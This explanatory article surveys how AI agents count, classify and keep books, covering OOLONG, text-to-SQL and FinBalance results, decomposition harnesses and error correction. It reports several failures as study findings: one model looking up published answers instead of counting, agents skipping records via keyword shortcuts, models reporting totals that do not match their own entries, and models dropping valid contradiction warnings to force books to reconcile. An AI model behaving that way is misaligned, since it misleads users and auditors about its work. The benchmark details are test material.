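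Those models wrote a single query and could not revise it. The agents that Ma and colleagues tested could explore the data, run code and correct themselves over many steps, but they faced harder questions. Each of the 104 questions drew on at least two databases, and most required matching badly formatted identifiers or extracting facts from text. GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent correctly on a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48 percent. Even with five attempts at each question, the best agent answered 70 percent correctly at least once.

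Only 11 percent of the agents' wrong answers came from choosing the wrong data. In 31 percent the plan was wrong, such as when an agent averaged the average ratings of books although the question required an average of all the reviews. In 57 percent the plan was sound but the code did not carry it out. For example, one agent searched medical records for "MALE" and also matched every "FEMALE". The exact shares are uncertain because an AI judge assigned these categories and fully agreed with a human on only 20 of 30 cases. A second AI judge also attributed most failures to the plan or the code.

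Published accuracy figures for database queries can be wrong because many answer keys contain mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) rescored 16 systems after correcting one widely used test. A system called CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from joint seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader dropped to seventh.

### What code does not solve

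Code nearly solves the problem of counting and calculating when an agent has a clear question about one clean table. Computers add reliably, and models write better code every year. But code moves the errors from the arithmetic to the specification, the exact statement of what to count and how, and a wrong specification affects every row in the same way.

Suppose the wholesaler's file has 600 part-paid invoices more than 30 days old, with $150 still owing on each. A query that selects only invoices marked "Unpaid" leaves out all of them, so the total is $90,000 too low. Random errors in both directions would mostly cancel, but these omissions all lower the total. Running the query again doesn't help, because it returns the same figure.

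*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested how much missing business knowledge contributes to models' errors. Three models each had one attempt at 99 questions about a retailer's database. With only a description of the tables, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered between 45 and 51 percent correctly. When they were also given a short document that defined the company's terms and explained quirks in the data, accuracy rose to about 68 percent for all three, and the differences between them almost disappeared.

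The inventory table recorded the stock on hand every day, and models without the document often added up all the days, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. Others took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today and found nothing, because the data ended in 2009. The researchers work for Cube, a company that sells software for managing such definitions, so they have an interest in the result. Even with the document, nearly a third of the answers were wrong.

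A company can also have software enforce the definitions. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system for car dealerships that checks each query before it runs. It rejects queries that omit a required filter, such as one that includes warranty work in revenue from paying customers, and queries that count each line of a repair order as a separate order. The model then has up to three chances to correct the query. In Pillai's tests, none of the four models got a query through without the required filters. But they still sometimes failed to refuse questions about figures the company had never defined, and the process used about five times as many tokens as writing the query directly.

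Even enforced definitions do not help if only a free-text note shows that a customer disputes an invoice, because the agent then has to judge the notes one by one.

### Scripts that people can read and run again

Errors in a specification are easier to find and fix than errors scattered across thousands of rows. The wholesaler's bookkeeper can read the four-line query and notice that it leaves out part-paid invoices. Changing the query to include them, and to add up the balances still owing instead of the full invoice amounts, corrects all 600. When a model reads the file and states a total itself, the bookkeeper has no query to check, and the model's written reasoning often does not lead to the number it gives, as Dai and Fan found.

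A saved script also gives the same answer each time it runs on the same data. If an agent writes a new script every month, the answer may change. In *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026), a DeepSeek model wrote two queries for the same table structure to find subscribers who follow a creator with more than one channel. One query was correct. The other counted channels across all the creators a person followed, so it also returned people who followed two creators with one channel each. Both ran without an error. If the bookkeeper has approved a script, the agent should reuse it.

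But a correct script can start giving wrong results when the data changes. To explain why formulas should refer to a whole table, Yen and colleagues give the example of a formula that adds up rows 5 to 7 and misses a new salesperson in row 8. The wholesaler's query would likewise miss every invoice with a new label such as "Disputed". A few extra lines can make the script stop with an error if a label is not on its list, so that somebody has to decide whether to count those invoices.

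## Totals that need a judgement about every record

Suppose a retailer wants to know how many of last year's 10,000 customer messages complained about late delivery. No column in the file records this. One customer writes "still waiting after three weeks", another writes "it was meant for her birthday, which was Tuesday", and a third mentions late deliveries but says this shop never has any. Accountants have the same problem when they sort expenses by purpose. "Dinner, $240" may be client entertainment, staff travel or a private meal, depending on the note beside it.

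An agent can search the messages for keywords, read the whole file and state a total, or judge the messages one at a time and use code to add up the results.

### Why keywords are not enough

Code gives exact totals when a rule defines what to count, but no simple rule captures "complains about late delivery". A search for "late" would count a satisfied customer who wrote "never late" and miss a complaint that a present arrived after the birthday.

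Keywords work better for some categories than for others. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) compared 48 search patterns with a language model trained for the task. The patterns put 52.7 percent of documents in the right category, and the model 95.0 percent. The patterns correctly classified 84 percent of documents with passwords and access keys, which have a recognizable format, but none of the confidential or medical documents.

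The choice between keywords and a language model can also change a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) sorted software changes by purpose, such as fixing a defect. Under the keyword rules, changes to code written by the AI tools Copilot and Codex had a different mix of purposes from changes to human-written code. None of the language-model approaches found a difference, and their labels matched a human's much more closely than the keyword labels did.

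### The OOLONG test

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, November 2025) is the standard test of whether a model can read a long file and report totals. Its synthetic half uses ten public collections of short texts, including spam messages, news headlines and app reviews, that people had already sorted into between two and ten categories. Each file contains many of these texts, each with a date and a user number but without its category. The files range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and one of about 131,000 tokens holds 3,182 records.

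The test has three types of questions. Counting questions cover, for example, which category is most common or how many records belong to it. User questions are about particular users' records, and timeline questions are about how the mix of categories changed over time. The instructions list the categories and give the number of records in the file, so the model does not have to work these out.

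An answer that is a category, a date, a user or a comparison has to match exactly. A number earns partial credit:

score = 0.75^|error|

where the error is the difference between the answer and the true count. An exact count scores 1, a count that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06. The rule ignores the size of the total, so 490 instead of 500 earns almost nothing. This is stricter than most measures of error, but still too lenient for a ledger.

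The other half, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons. Typical questions are how many times the players rolled dice or how many spells they cast in an episode. Fans had already compiled these statistics by hand.

The nine models that Bertsch and colleagues tested had to answer from the text alone. On the synthetic half, all of them scored below 50 out of 100 at 128,000 tokens, although the best had scored above 85 on short files:

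| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| o3 | 87 | 63 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 |

Models lost some points because they never finished answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro often reached its output limit while still reasoning and returned nothing. DeepSeek R1 gave no answer in 60 percent of the sampled attempts, probably because it tried to label every record in its written reasoning and ran out of room.

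To find out whether the models were bad at labelling or at adding up, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category beside every record and asked GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano the same questions again. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer files, so most of the errors came from picking out the relevant records and adding them up rather than from labelling.

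This result does not mean that labelling is easy in general, because Bertsch and colleagues chose simple categories and removed every text that two weaker models had both mislabelled. The messages a retailer receives include sarcasm, half-finished sentences and several complaints at once, so labelling errors are likely to matter more.

### Newer scores

The scores from 2025 are out of date. In September 2026, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 50 OOLONG questions about files of 128,000 tokens. It scored 64 percent when it read the file directly, and more with each of four harnesses:

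| How GPT-5.6 Sol worked | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file directly | 64% | $0.69 |
| ReAct, with search tools | 70% | $0.75 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent | 74% | $2.08 |
| Recursive language model | 78% | $3.70 |
| mini-swe-agent, a simpler coding agent | 86% | $0.22 |

The best harness was also the cheapest, so spending more on model calls does not guarantee a better total.

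Long files are still harder than short ones for a model that only reads. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026), GPT-5.4's score fell from 72 at 10,000 tokens to 48 at 320,000, even though its context window holds a million. Open-weight models can do well when they have tools. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 280 OOLONG questions, as agents whose only tool was a command line. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 81.7 and MiMo-V2-Flash scored 92.4.

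These researchers chose different questions and file lengths, so their scores cannot be used to rank the models. None of them tested the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, which may do better still.

### Labelling one record at a time

Bertsch and colleagues point out that the synthetic half of their test has a simple solution. A program can ask a model to label each record separately and then count the labels. This is decomposition, and for the retailer's messages it looks like this:

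```
split the file into numbered messages
for each message:
    send the instructions and this message to the model
    if the reply is not an allowed label:
        ask again, up to three times
        if it still fails, mark the message "failed"
    save the message number and the label
check that every message number appears exactly once
count the saved labels
```

The split has to follow the boundaries between records. If the program cuts the file every 8,000 tokens, some messages will be split across two pieces, and the model may count them twice or not at all. Sandlund's agents avoid this by each handling only the records that start in their own piece and reading past its end to finish the last one.

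A bad split can also leave records out. In an example from *PEEK* (2026), an agent had to rank the categories among 388 records. Its code split them into ten batches of 30, so the agent labelled 300 records, ignored the other 88 and named the wrong category. Comparing the number of labels with the number of records would have exposed the mistake.

Each message goes to the model in a fresh call, which contains only the instructions and that message. The model doesn't have to keep a running total or distinguish the message from earlier ones, so message 9,000 is no harder than message 1. The calls don't depend on each other, so many can run at the same time.

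The format check prevents "late delivery", "Late" and "delivery delay" from being counted as three categories. It cannot detect a wrong label that is on the list, such as "damaged goods" for a parcel that was only late.

Sandlund's harness shows why code should do the adding. It had no code tool, so agents combined each other's counts in text. Sandlund trained a small model to split files among agents in this way, with only 8,000 tokens of context per agent. The model roughly matched GPT-5.4 on documents of 40,000 tokens or more, but labelling and merging errors accumulated as documents got longer, and its scores on counting questions stayed between 40 and 45.

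The main drawback of separate calls is the cost of rereading the instructions for every message. If the instructions take 300 tokens and the average message 50, the model has to read 3.5 million tokens to label 10,000 messages. Sending 20 messages in each call reduces this to 650,000. In a batch, the model can skip a message or swap two labels, so it should return each label with its message number.

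The saved labels also let staff check the total. If it looks odd, they can open the messages labelled "late delivery" and see what went wrong.

### Who runs the loop

In the outline above, an ordinary program goes through the messages. Somebody has to write that program, and researchers have divided the work between the model and its harness in different ways.

#### Recursive language models

In a recursive language model, the harness loads the file into a Python session as a variable instead of putting it in the main model's context window. It gives the main model only the file's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code that inspects the file, splits it and sends the pieces to new model calls, usually in a loop. The code stores the replies in other variables and can add them up.

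Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested this in *Recursive Language Models* with 50 OOLONG questions about files of 131,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 44 when it read the file itself and 56 as a recursive language model, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling pieces of the file. Letting the called models make further calls raised the score to at most 58. The average cost per question rose from $0.14 to between $0.43 and $1.10.

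The method depends on the model writing working code. Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 36 to 48 with one level of calls but fell to 26 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which were frequent in Qwen's code and spread through the extra calls.

#### Recursive Agent Harnesses

A Recursive Agent Harness sends each piece to a complete agent instead of a single model call. *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, by Lumer, Paul and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC (2026), describes a main agent that writes a script to start many sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent has its own context window, can read files and run code, and writes its result to a shared file.

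They used 199 OOLONG questions about files of 1,000 to 4 million tokens:

| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole file | GPT-5 | 59 |
| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | 64 |
| Codex, a single coding agent | GPT-5 | 72 |
| Recursive Agent Harness | GPT-5 | 81 |
| Recursive Agent Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 |

Lumer and colleagues ran only the last two and took the other scores from an earlier study of the same questions. The gain over Codex is 9.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.2 to 14.8, so it is probably real but may be small.

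Scores still fell on longer files when the work was split. With GPT-5, the harness scored 93 or more at every length up to 16,000 tokens, but between 53 and 80 on files of 262,000 tokens or more, though there were only about 15 questions at each length. Some decline is expected even when the splitting works perfectly. A longer file has more records, so the same rate of labelling errors puts the count further off, and OOLONG's scoring rule penalizes the absolute error.

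#### Lossless Context Management

Both methods rely on the model to write the loop, which may differ each time. In Lossless Context Management, the harness provides the loop instead. Ehrlich and Blackman built it into a coding agent called Volt (*LCM*, 2026). The name "lossless" refers to another feature, which keeps the original of every message when the harness summarizes a long conversation.

To label a file, the model makes one tool call that specifies the file, the question to ask about each record and the required format of the answer. The harness then sends each record to a fresh model call, 16 at a time by default, and checks the format of each reply. If the format is wrong, the harness retries the call with an explanation of the error, and it marks the record as failed if the retries run out. It also tracks which records are waiting, running, finished or failed. Finally, the model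 writes a script that adds up the results.

Ehrlich and Blackman, who work for the company that makes Volt, compared it with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model and could use the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for labelling. On OOLONG questions about files of 8,000 to a million tokens, Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, while Opus 4.6 without a harness averaged about 46. Claude Code scored slightly higher at the two shortest lengths, and Volt scored higher at all the others.

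Ehrlich and Blackman also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized the public texts used in OOLONG, which may affect every score on the test. In one run in Claude Code, the model matched all 3,182 questions in the file to the published answers, according to its output, and took the count from them. The researchers left such runs out of their main results. Including them cuts Volt's lead from 4.5 points to 2.3. No model will have seen the answers for a retailer's own messages, so scores on public data may overstate how well a model would do on them.

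#### Choosing between them

The published scores do not show which method is best. Recursive language models scored 56 to 58 in one study, 64 in another and 78 in a third, but the studies used different models and questions. For a tally that applies the same question to every record, a loop run by the harness has practical advantages: it doesn't skip records because of a coding error, it retries failures, and it works the same way every month. A loop that the model writes is more flexible and can, for example, send only the unclear messages to a stronger model. Ehrlich and Blackman accept that the case for a loop run by the harness may weaken as models get better at writing their own.

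### Counts are harder than comparisons

An average score doesn't show how often an agent gets a count exactly right. Lumer and colleagues' harness, running GPT-5, scored 87 to 89 on questions about categories, users and comparisons, but only 69 on questions with a numerical answer. An agent can tell that complaints about delivery outnumber complaints about price even if both totals are slightly off.

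Lumer and colleagues argue that the scoring rule makes the numeric results look worse than the agents' reasoning was, because it takes points off for being off by one or two. For bookkeeping, which needs exact counts, the rule makes the results look too good, since an agent that was off by one on every question would still score 75. The harness's score of 69 is an average over 59 questions, for a total of about 40.9 points. Each exact answer earns a full point, so the harness gave the exact count for at most 40 of the 59.

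### When the agent does not split the work

An agent that can label every record may still take a shortcut, most commonly by going back to keywords. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the recursive model from calling other models, it had to search for keywords, and GPT-5's score fell to 36, below the 44 it got from simply reading the file. Lumer and colleagues likewise attribute Codex's lower score to its use of search patterns instead of judging each record.

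Training can teach an agent to search for patterns instead of reading every record. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an open-weight model on the game transcripts in OOLONG-real, rewarding correct answers. One version worked alone and could not fit a whole transcript into its context window during training. It learned to search for patterns and scored 0.20 out of 1. The other version could pass pieces of the transcript to copies of itself. It learned to read everything in pieces and scored 0.32. On questions where both earned some credit, the searching agent took 13 seconds and the reading agent took 175, so an unusually fast answer can be a sign that the agent skipped records.

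Agents also sometimes fail to split the work, or split it badly. Lumer and colleagues report that on a few questions, mostly about long files, the main agent answered directly without starting any sub-agents. They also write that every run started sub-agents, so it is unclear how often this happened. Sandlund gave several models a tool for calling copies of themselves, without training them to use it. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 used it only occasionally, and sometimes passed the entire question to a copy unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 split the documents sensibly but started so many copies that a test of 100 questions cost more than $300, and it still counted too many records.

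Better instructions reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that showing the model examples of a good split improved both its first attempt and its final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. The retailer can also ask for the file of labels along with the total, because an agent that only searched for keywords will have no label for most messages.

### Records that cannot be judged alone

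Decomposition works when each record contains everything needed to label it. OOLONG-real doesn't meet this condition, because players may discuss one spell for many lines, return to it an hour later, or agree afterwards that it never happened. An agent that labels each line separately could count the same spell several times.

A customer who writes three times about one missing parcel has sent three messages but has one complaint. The retailer has to decide which to count. If it wants to count complaints, the program should group the messages by order number before it sends them to the model.

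An agent can find some facts only by comparing records. For example, two employees may each claim the full cost of the same dinner, and both claims look fine separately. To test a similar problem, Pham and colleagues wrote 700 short memos, 15 of which contained a claim that contradicted the others, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find exactly those 15. It found the full set in 44 percent of attempts when it read the memos directly, but in only 10 percent with OpenCode, which often reread the memos or checked them in overlapping groups. It succeeded every time with mini-swe-agent, which collected the facts from all the memos in a table and ran a script to compare them. The same approach would suit expense claims. The model would extract the date, restaurant and amount from each receipt, and code would look for matches.

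### How accurate labels give a wrong total

Even if the agent labels every message separately and the code adds up perfectly, the total can be badly wrong. Suppose that 500 of the retailer's 10,000 messages really complain about late delivery. The agent finds 95 percent of them, and wrongly gives the same label to 2 percent of the other 9,500:

| | Labelled "late delivery" | Labelled something else | Total |
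|---|---|---|---|
| Really about late delivery | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Really about something else | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

The agent labels 9,785 messages correctly, or 97.9 percent, but reports 665 complaints about late delivery, a third more than there are. These complaints are rare, like the refunds among the shop's card transactions, so false positives far outnumber misses.

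The problem is worse for rarer categories. If only 50 messages were about late delivery, the same agent would report about 247. The agent would also underestimate changes over time. If the true number doubled from 500 to 1,000, the reported number would rise by only 70 percent, from 665 to 1,130.

None of the checks in the loop would catch this, because every message has exactly one label, every label is on the list, and the categories add up to 10,000. Using several models and taking the majority label may not help much either. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that its three models shared many of their errors, so combining them did little better than the best one alone.

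### Correcting the count

The retailer can correct the total if it knows the agent's error rates. Let π be the true share of messages about late delivery, d the detection rate (the share of those messages that the agent finds), and f the false-positive rate (the share of other messages that it wrongly includes). The observed rate q, the share of all messages that the agent labels "late delivery", is then

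q = dπ + f(1 − π)

The first term is the messages that it labels correctly and the second is the false positives. Collecting the terms with π gives q − f = π(d − f), and so

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

or, in words, the observed rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In the example, q is 0.0665, d is 0.95 and f is 0.02:

π = (0.0665 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.0465 / 0.93 = 0.05

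Five percent of 10,000 is 500, the true number.

The formula returned exactly 500 because the example used the exact error rates. In practice, the retailer has to estimate them by having staff label a random sample of the messages and comparing those labels with the agent's. In a sample of 1,000 messages, about 50 will concern late delivery and 950 something else. The estimates of d and f will be slightly off, so the corrected count will typically be about 50 too high or too low. If the retailer ignored the agent and multiplied the number of late-delivery messages in the sample by ten, the result would typically be off by about 70. The agent's labels therefore improve the estimate, but less than their 97.9 percent accuracy might suggest. Halving the remaining error would take about four times as many hand-labelled messages.

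Rare categories need larger samples. *Quantifying Organizational Environmental Action from Web Data and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which an expert classified 1,200 randomly chosen passages from organizations' websites. The researchers planned the sample assuming that the expert would mark 1 percent of the passages as environmental action and the model 4 percent. At 1 percent, the sample would contain only about 12 true cases, too few to measure the model's detection rate well.

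The correction also assumes that the error rates in the sample apply to the whole file. They may not if the retailer measured them in June and a strike at the delivery company in December changed what customers wrote about. A new model or new labelling instructions would also require a new sample. A negative corrected count means that either the sample was too small or the rates have changed. This happens, for example, if the measured false-positive rate is 3 percent but the agent put only 2.5 percent of the messages in the category.

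With more than two categories, the retailer needs to know how often the agent mistakes each one for each of the others. The single equation becomes one equation for each category, and a program can solve them together. Ten categories allow 90 kinds of mistake, and a sample of 1,000 messages will contain few or no examples of many of them.

Correcting the total doesn't correct the individual labels. If the retailer wants to apologise to every customer whose parcel was late, staff can read the 665 messages the agent labelled as late parcels and remove the 190 that are about something else. But the 25 messages about late parcels that the agent missed are still among the 9,335 it put in other categories.

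## From source documents to a balance sheet

A bookkeeper often starts with a folder of invoices, bank statements and contracts. To turn them into accounts, the bookkeeper reads each document, writes the journal entries, adds them up and notices when two documents conflict. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on this whole job, using the documents of invented companies. The end product was a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns (its assets), what it owes (its liabilities) and the difference, which belongs to the owners (its equity).

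### One purchase in four documents

One record in the test covers a quarter at a manufacturer. The model receives 24 documents as plain text, the company's opening balances and a list of the accounts it may use. Some documents require a journal entry. Others, such as contracts and tax certificates, only provide details that an entry depends on, and a few are distractors that need no entry. The prompt doesn't mark which documents belong to which group.

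Four of the documents relate to one purchase, which the supplier invoiced in British pounds:

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| D017, supplier invoice | £37,480.16 |
| D018, exchange-rate notice | $1.3234 to the pound on April 25, which makes the invoice worth $49,601.24 |
| D019, payment advice | $51,422.78 paid, at $1.3720 to the pound |
| D023, bank statement | $51,422.78 paid out on June 6 |

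From these, the model has to write three entries and cite the documents that support each one:

| Debit | Credit | Amount | Documents to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Materials Inventory | Accounts Payable | $49,601.24 | D017, D018 |
| Accounts Payable | Cash | $49,601.24 | D017, D019 |
| Foreign Exchange Loss | Cash | $1,821.54 | D017, D019 |

Accounts Payable is what the company owes its suppliers. It is a liability, so credits raise it and debits lower it. The first entry records the materials and the debt at the April rate. The second entry clears the debt. The pound had risen by the time the company paid, so the third entry records the extra cost as a loss. The two credits to Cash add up to the $51,422.78 on the bank statement.

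Wrong entries could also match the bank records. If the model recorded the materials at the $51,422.78 that the company eventually paid, debits would equal credits and cash would be correct. But inventory and profit would each be $1,821.54 too high, because the loss would not be recorded.

The full record requires 23 entries. The model then has to report the balance sheet at the end of the quarter, with assets of $719,627.12, liabilities of $330,057.95 and equity of $389,569.17.

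### The records and the models

Of the 710 records, 480 contain consistent documents. These cover eight industries, three period lengths (a month, a quarter and a year) and five difficulty levels, with four records for each combination. The other 230 each contain a deliberate contradiction, with ten records for each of 23 types of contradiction. The easiest records have about 8 to 12 documents and simple transactions, while the hardest have 25 to 35 documents and combine topics such as leases, foreign currency and deferred tax. Tumpati and colleagues used a smaller set of 143 records, 120 consistent and 23 contradictory, for follow-up experiments.

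Each model wrote its entries, balance sheet and any warning in a single reply, without code or accounting software. Five of the six had reasoning turned off, and GPT-5 used a low reasoning setting. The main results therefore show what a model can do alone, and an agent that can use a ledger program might do much better.

Newer versions of all six models are now available. GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its replacement. Claude Haiku 4.5 is still available, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists the newer Claude Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek set July 24 as the end date for "deepseek-chat", the model name the researchers used, and announced V4.1 Flash in September (*Change Log*, 2026). Alibaba has followed Qwen 3 with Qwen3.5. By October, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues were testing Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, the successors of Gemini 3 Flash and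 Grok-4.3 (*TreasuryQA Bench*, 2026).

### The reported balance sheet and the replayed one

Tumpati and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. The first score checks the balance sheet that the model reports. The second checks a new balance sheet, which a ledger program computes by applying the model's own entries to each account's opening balance. Under both scores, a balance sheet counts as right only if every section matches the answer key to within one cent.

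If a model added up its entries correctly, the two scores would be the same. For four of the six models, they were far apart:

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 46% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 55% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7% | 47% | 98% |
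| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 29% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1% | 30% | 94% |

The best reported score was GPT-5's 46 percent. For the last four models, the replayed score was 26 to 41 percentage points higher than the reported one. The gap was widest for DeepSeek Chat, whose entries led to the correct balance sheet for 47 percent of the records, but which reported the correct one for only 7 percent.

In the paper's example of such a mismatch, a model reports $48,500 in current assets (cash and other assets that a company expects to use within a year). Replaying its entries gives $51,300, which is $2,800 more. This shows that the model's answer is inconsistent with its entries, but the entries could be wrong too.

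GPT-5 had no gap and wrote most of the expected entries. This may be because it was the only model with reasoning on, so it could work through the sums before answering. It also had the largest output allowance. The experiment did not vary these settings separately, so the cause is uncertain. Grok's gap was small because it wrote only 40 percent of the expected entries, and its balance sheets often agreed with that incomplete ledger.

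The replayed score is more useful for a company that keeps its books in accounting software, because the company doesn't need the model to add up the balance sheet. The ranking changes on this score. Gemini 3 Flash comes first with 55 percent, and GPT-5 falls slightly behind DeepSeek Chat. Gemini 3 Flash's entries still gave a wrong balance sheet for nearly half of the records.

Harder accounting lowered both scores. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the share of Gemini's reported balance sheets that were correct fell from about 90 percent to almost zero, and the replayed score fell from 100 to 46 percent. Irrelevant documents had a smaller effect. Adding five of them to the relevant documents cut the replayed score by 17 points, and adding 30 cut it by 18.

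Foreign-currency records like the manufacturer's were among the hardest. Gemini and GPT-5 each wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet for 8 percent of them, and the other four models did so for none. On deferred tax, Gemini scored 25 percent, DeepSeek 8 percent and the rest zero. These groups of records are small, so the percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that a model can have a good average score and still almost never get one type of transaction right.

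### Correct entries with the wrong documents

The replayed score ignores citations, which were often wrong. Tumpati and colleagues studied citations most closely in Gemini 3 Flash, the model they used for most follow-up experiments. On the smaller set, 52 percent of its entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Its score for matching entries was 57 percent when citations did not count, and 5 percent on the strict score, which also requires the right citations.

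Wrong citations were also the model's most common error on the 480 consistent records. They affected 3,890 entries, compared with 1,033 missing entries, 584 extra ones, 202 arithmetic errors and 85 wrong accounts.

Wrong citations matter because an auditor tests an entry by checking the documents behind it. If an auditor picks 25 of Gemini's otherwise correct entries, about 13 will have the wrong citations at the 52 percent rate. The auditor then has to search the folder for the right documents, and until they are found, can't tell a genuine purchase from one that never happened. A wrong citation can also hide a duplicate, because two entries for one invoice are easier to spot if both cite it. Checking that the ledger balances won't reveal a wrong citation, because an entry balances whatever document it cites.

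Firmer instructions about citations lowered the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 2.9-point reduction to no change. Removing every irrelevant document lowered it by 26 points, so the model's main difficulty was choosing among similar documents. A company could group documents by invoice or payment reference before giving them to the model, as long as the references are reliable. But even with only relevant documents in the prompt, about a quarter of the citations were wrong.

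Some of those errors may be harmless, because the scoring requires an entry to cite exactly the same documents as the answer key. In the manufacturer's record, the key supports the payment with the invoice and the payment advice. An entry that also cited the bank statement would count as wrong, although an auditor would welcome the extra evidence. Leaving out the exchange-rate notice would be a real problem, because nobody could tell how £37,480.16 became $49,601.24. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) tests AI auditors with a more lenient rule, which accepts a finding if it names the right type of error and at least one of its citations leads to the record at fault.

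### Documents that contradict each other

Some sets of documents have no correct balance sheet. In one contradictory record, an invoice charges a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate, but the certificate has expired, and a tax notice in the same folder gives a California rate of 8.25 percent. The model should report a conflict over the tax exemption and leave the entries and balance sheet empty, so that someone can find out what the customer owes.

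Across the six models, there were 1,380 attempts at contradictory records. The models noticed that something was wrong in 80 percent of them and identified the right type of contradiction in 72 percent. Success varied widely by type, with 60 attempts at each:

| Contradiction | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| A bank statement's closing balance does not fit its transactions | 98% |
| The two sides of a transfer between banks differ | 97% |
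| A tax exemption is invalid or has expired | 82% |
| Two incompatible transactions share a reference number | 68% |
| An invoice's subtotal and tax do not add up to its total | 60% |
| An invoice uses the tax rules of the wrong place | 37% |
| A claim to recover tax lacks support in the documents | 23% |

To catch the hardest types of error on this list, a model has to know which tax rule applies. Checking an invoice total takes only one addition, but the models still missed or misnamed four in ten of the errors in these totals. Once a model had extracted the three amounts, a short program could make the same check on every invoice.

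### What happened when a program checked the totals

Many models reported totals that did not follow from their entries, so Tumpati and colleagues tried pointing out the mismatch to them. The ledger program replayed the entries in the first reply and compared the result with the reported balance sheet. If a section differed, the model received both figures and the difference, as in the $48,500 example, and could revise its answer once. The message did not include the correct figure or indicate which entry might be wrong.

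Feedback raised the accuracy of reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B. It also worked better than choosing among several attempts. On 45 records, Gemini made entries that led to the right balance sheet but reported a wrong one. It corrected 38 of these in one revision after feedback. When the researchers instead took three new answers for each record and used the ledger program to help select the best, they got the right balance sheet for 13.

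But the models became worse at identifying contradictory documents. The share they identified correctly fell by 13 points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude. The smaller set had only 23 contradictory records, so these drops represent 3, 4 and 12 records. Gemini's drop could be due to chance. But a second round of feedback increased it to 22 points, which is harder to attribute to chance because the confidence interval is 5 to 40 points.

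Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushes models toward reconciling. If a model's first reply contains no warning, the feedback lists differences between totals without suggesting that the documents themselves may conflict. The obvious response is to change figures until the totals agree. This is useful when the documents are sound, but when they contradict each other, the model produces a balance sheet when it should not have produced one, much as a bookkeeper might post a plug, an entry made only to close a gap.

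This explanation is probably incomplete. A first reply without a warning would have counted as a miss anyway, so it cannot lower the score by itself. The models must also have withdrawn or changed some correct warnings when they revised their answers, or given fewer in the first place.

This feedback is of little benefit to a company with accounting software, because there is no second balance sheet to correct. Other feedback carries a similar risk, such as telling an agent only that its cash balance is $300 away from the bank's. One precaution is to have a separate model call look for contradictions before any totals are available, and to keep its warnings even if the totals later agree.

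### Invented companies and clean text

Exact scoring was possible because the companies were invented. People wrote the accounting rules and business situations, and a program combined them into records and computed the correct entries. The program can also generate new records, which helps if future models were trained on the published ones.

Accountants and finance professionals found the answers sound. A certified accountant reviewed all 143 records in the smaller set, rejected none and suggested minor fixes to seven. The accountant also confirmed that all 23 contradictions were real, but thought three were loosely labeled. A model could therefore recognize one of those three problems and still lose the point for naming it differently.

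The generated documents can still be odd. The published excerpt of the manufacturer's invoice lists two items, a "consulting sprint" and "foreign-currency support", but the answer key records the purchase as raw materials. A bookkeeper would probably ask about that before posting the purchase. The test also settles many questions in advance, such as which accounts exist and how to treat each tax, while real companies leave some of these open.

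The biggest simplification is the clean text, since real folders contain faint scans, handwriting and missing pages. Theodoro and Theodoro measured how poor scans affect a program with fixed rules that checks the books of invented Brazilian companies. They calculated the cost of its mistakes as the expected fines for errors it missed, plus 250 reais for each false alarm. The average cost rose from 108 reais with clean scans to 4,937 with noisy ones because the program could no longer read the documents reliably.

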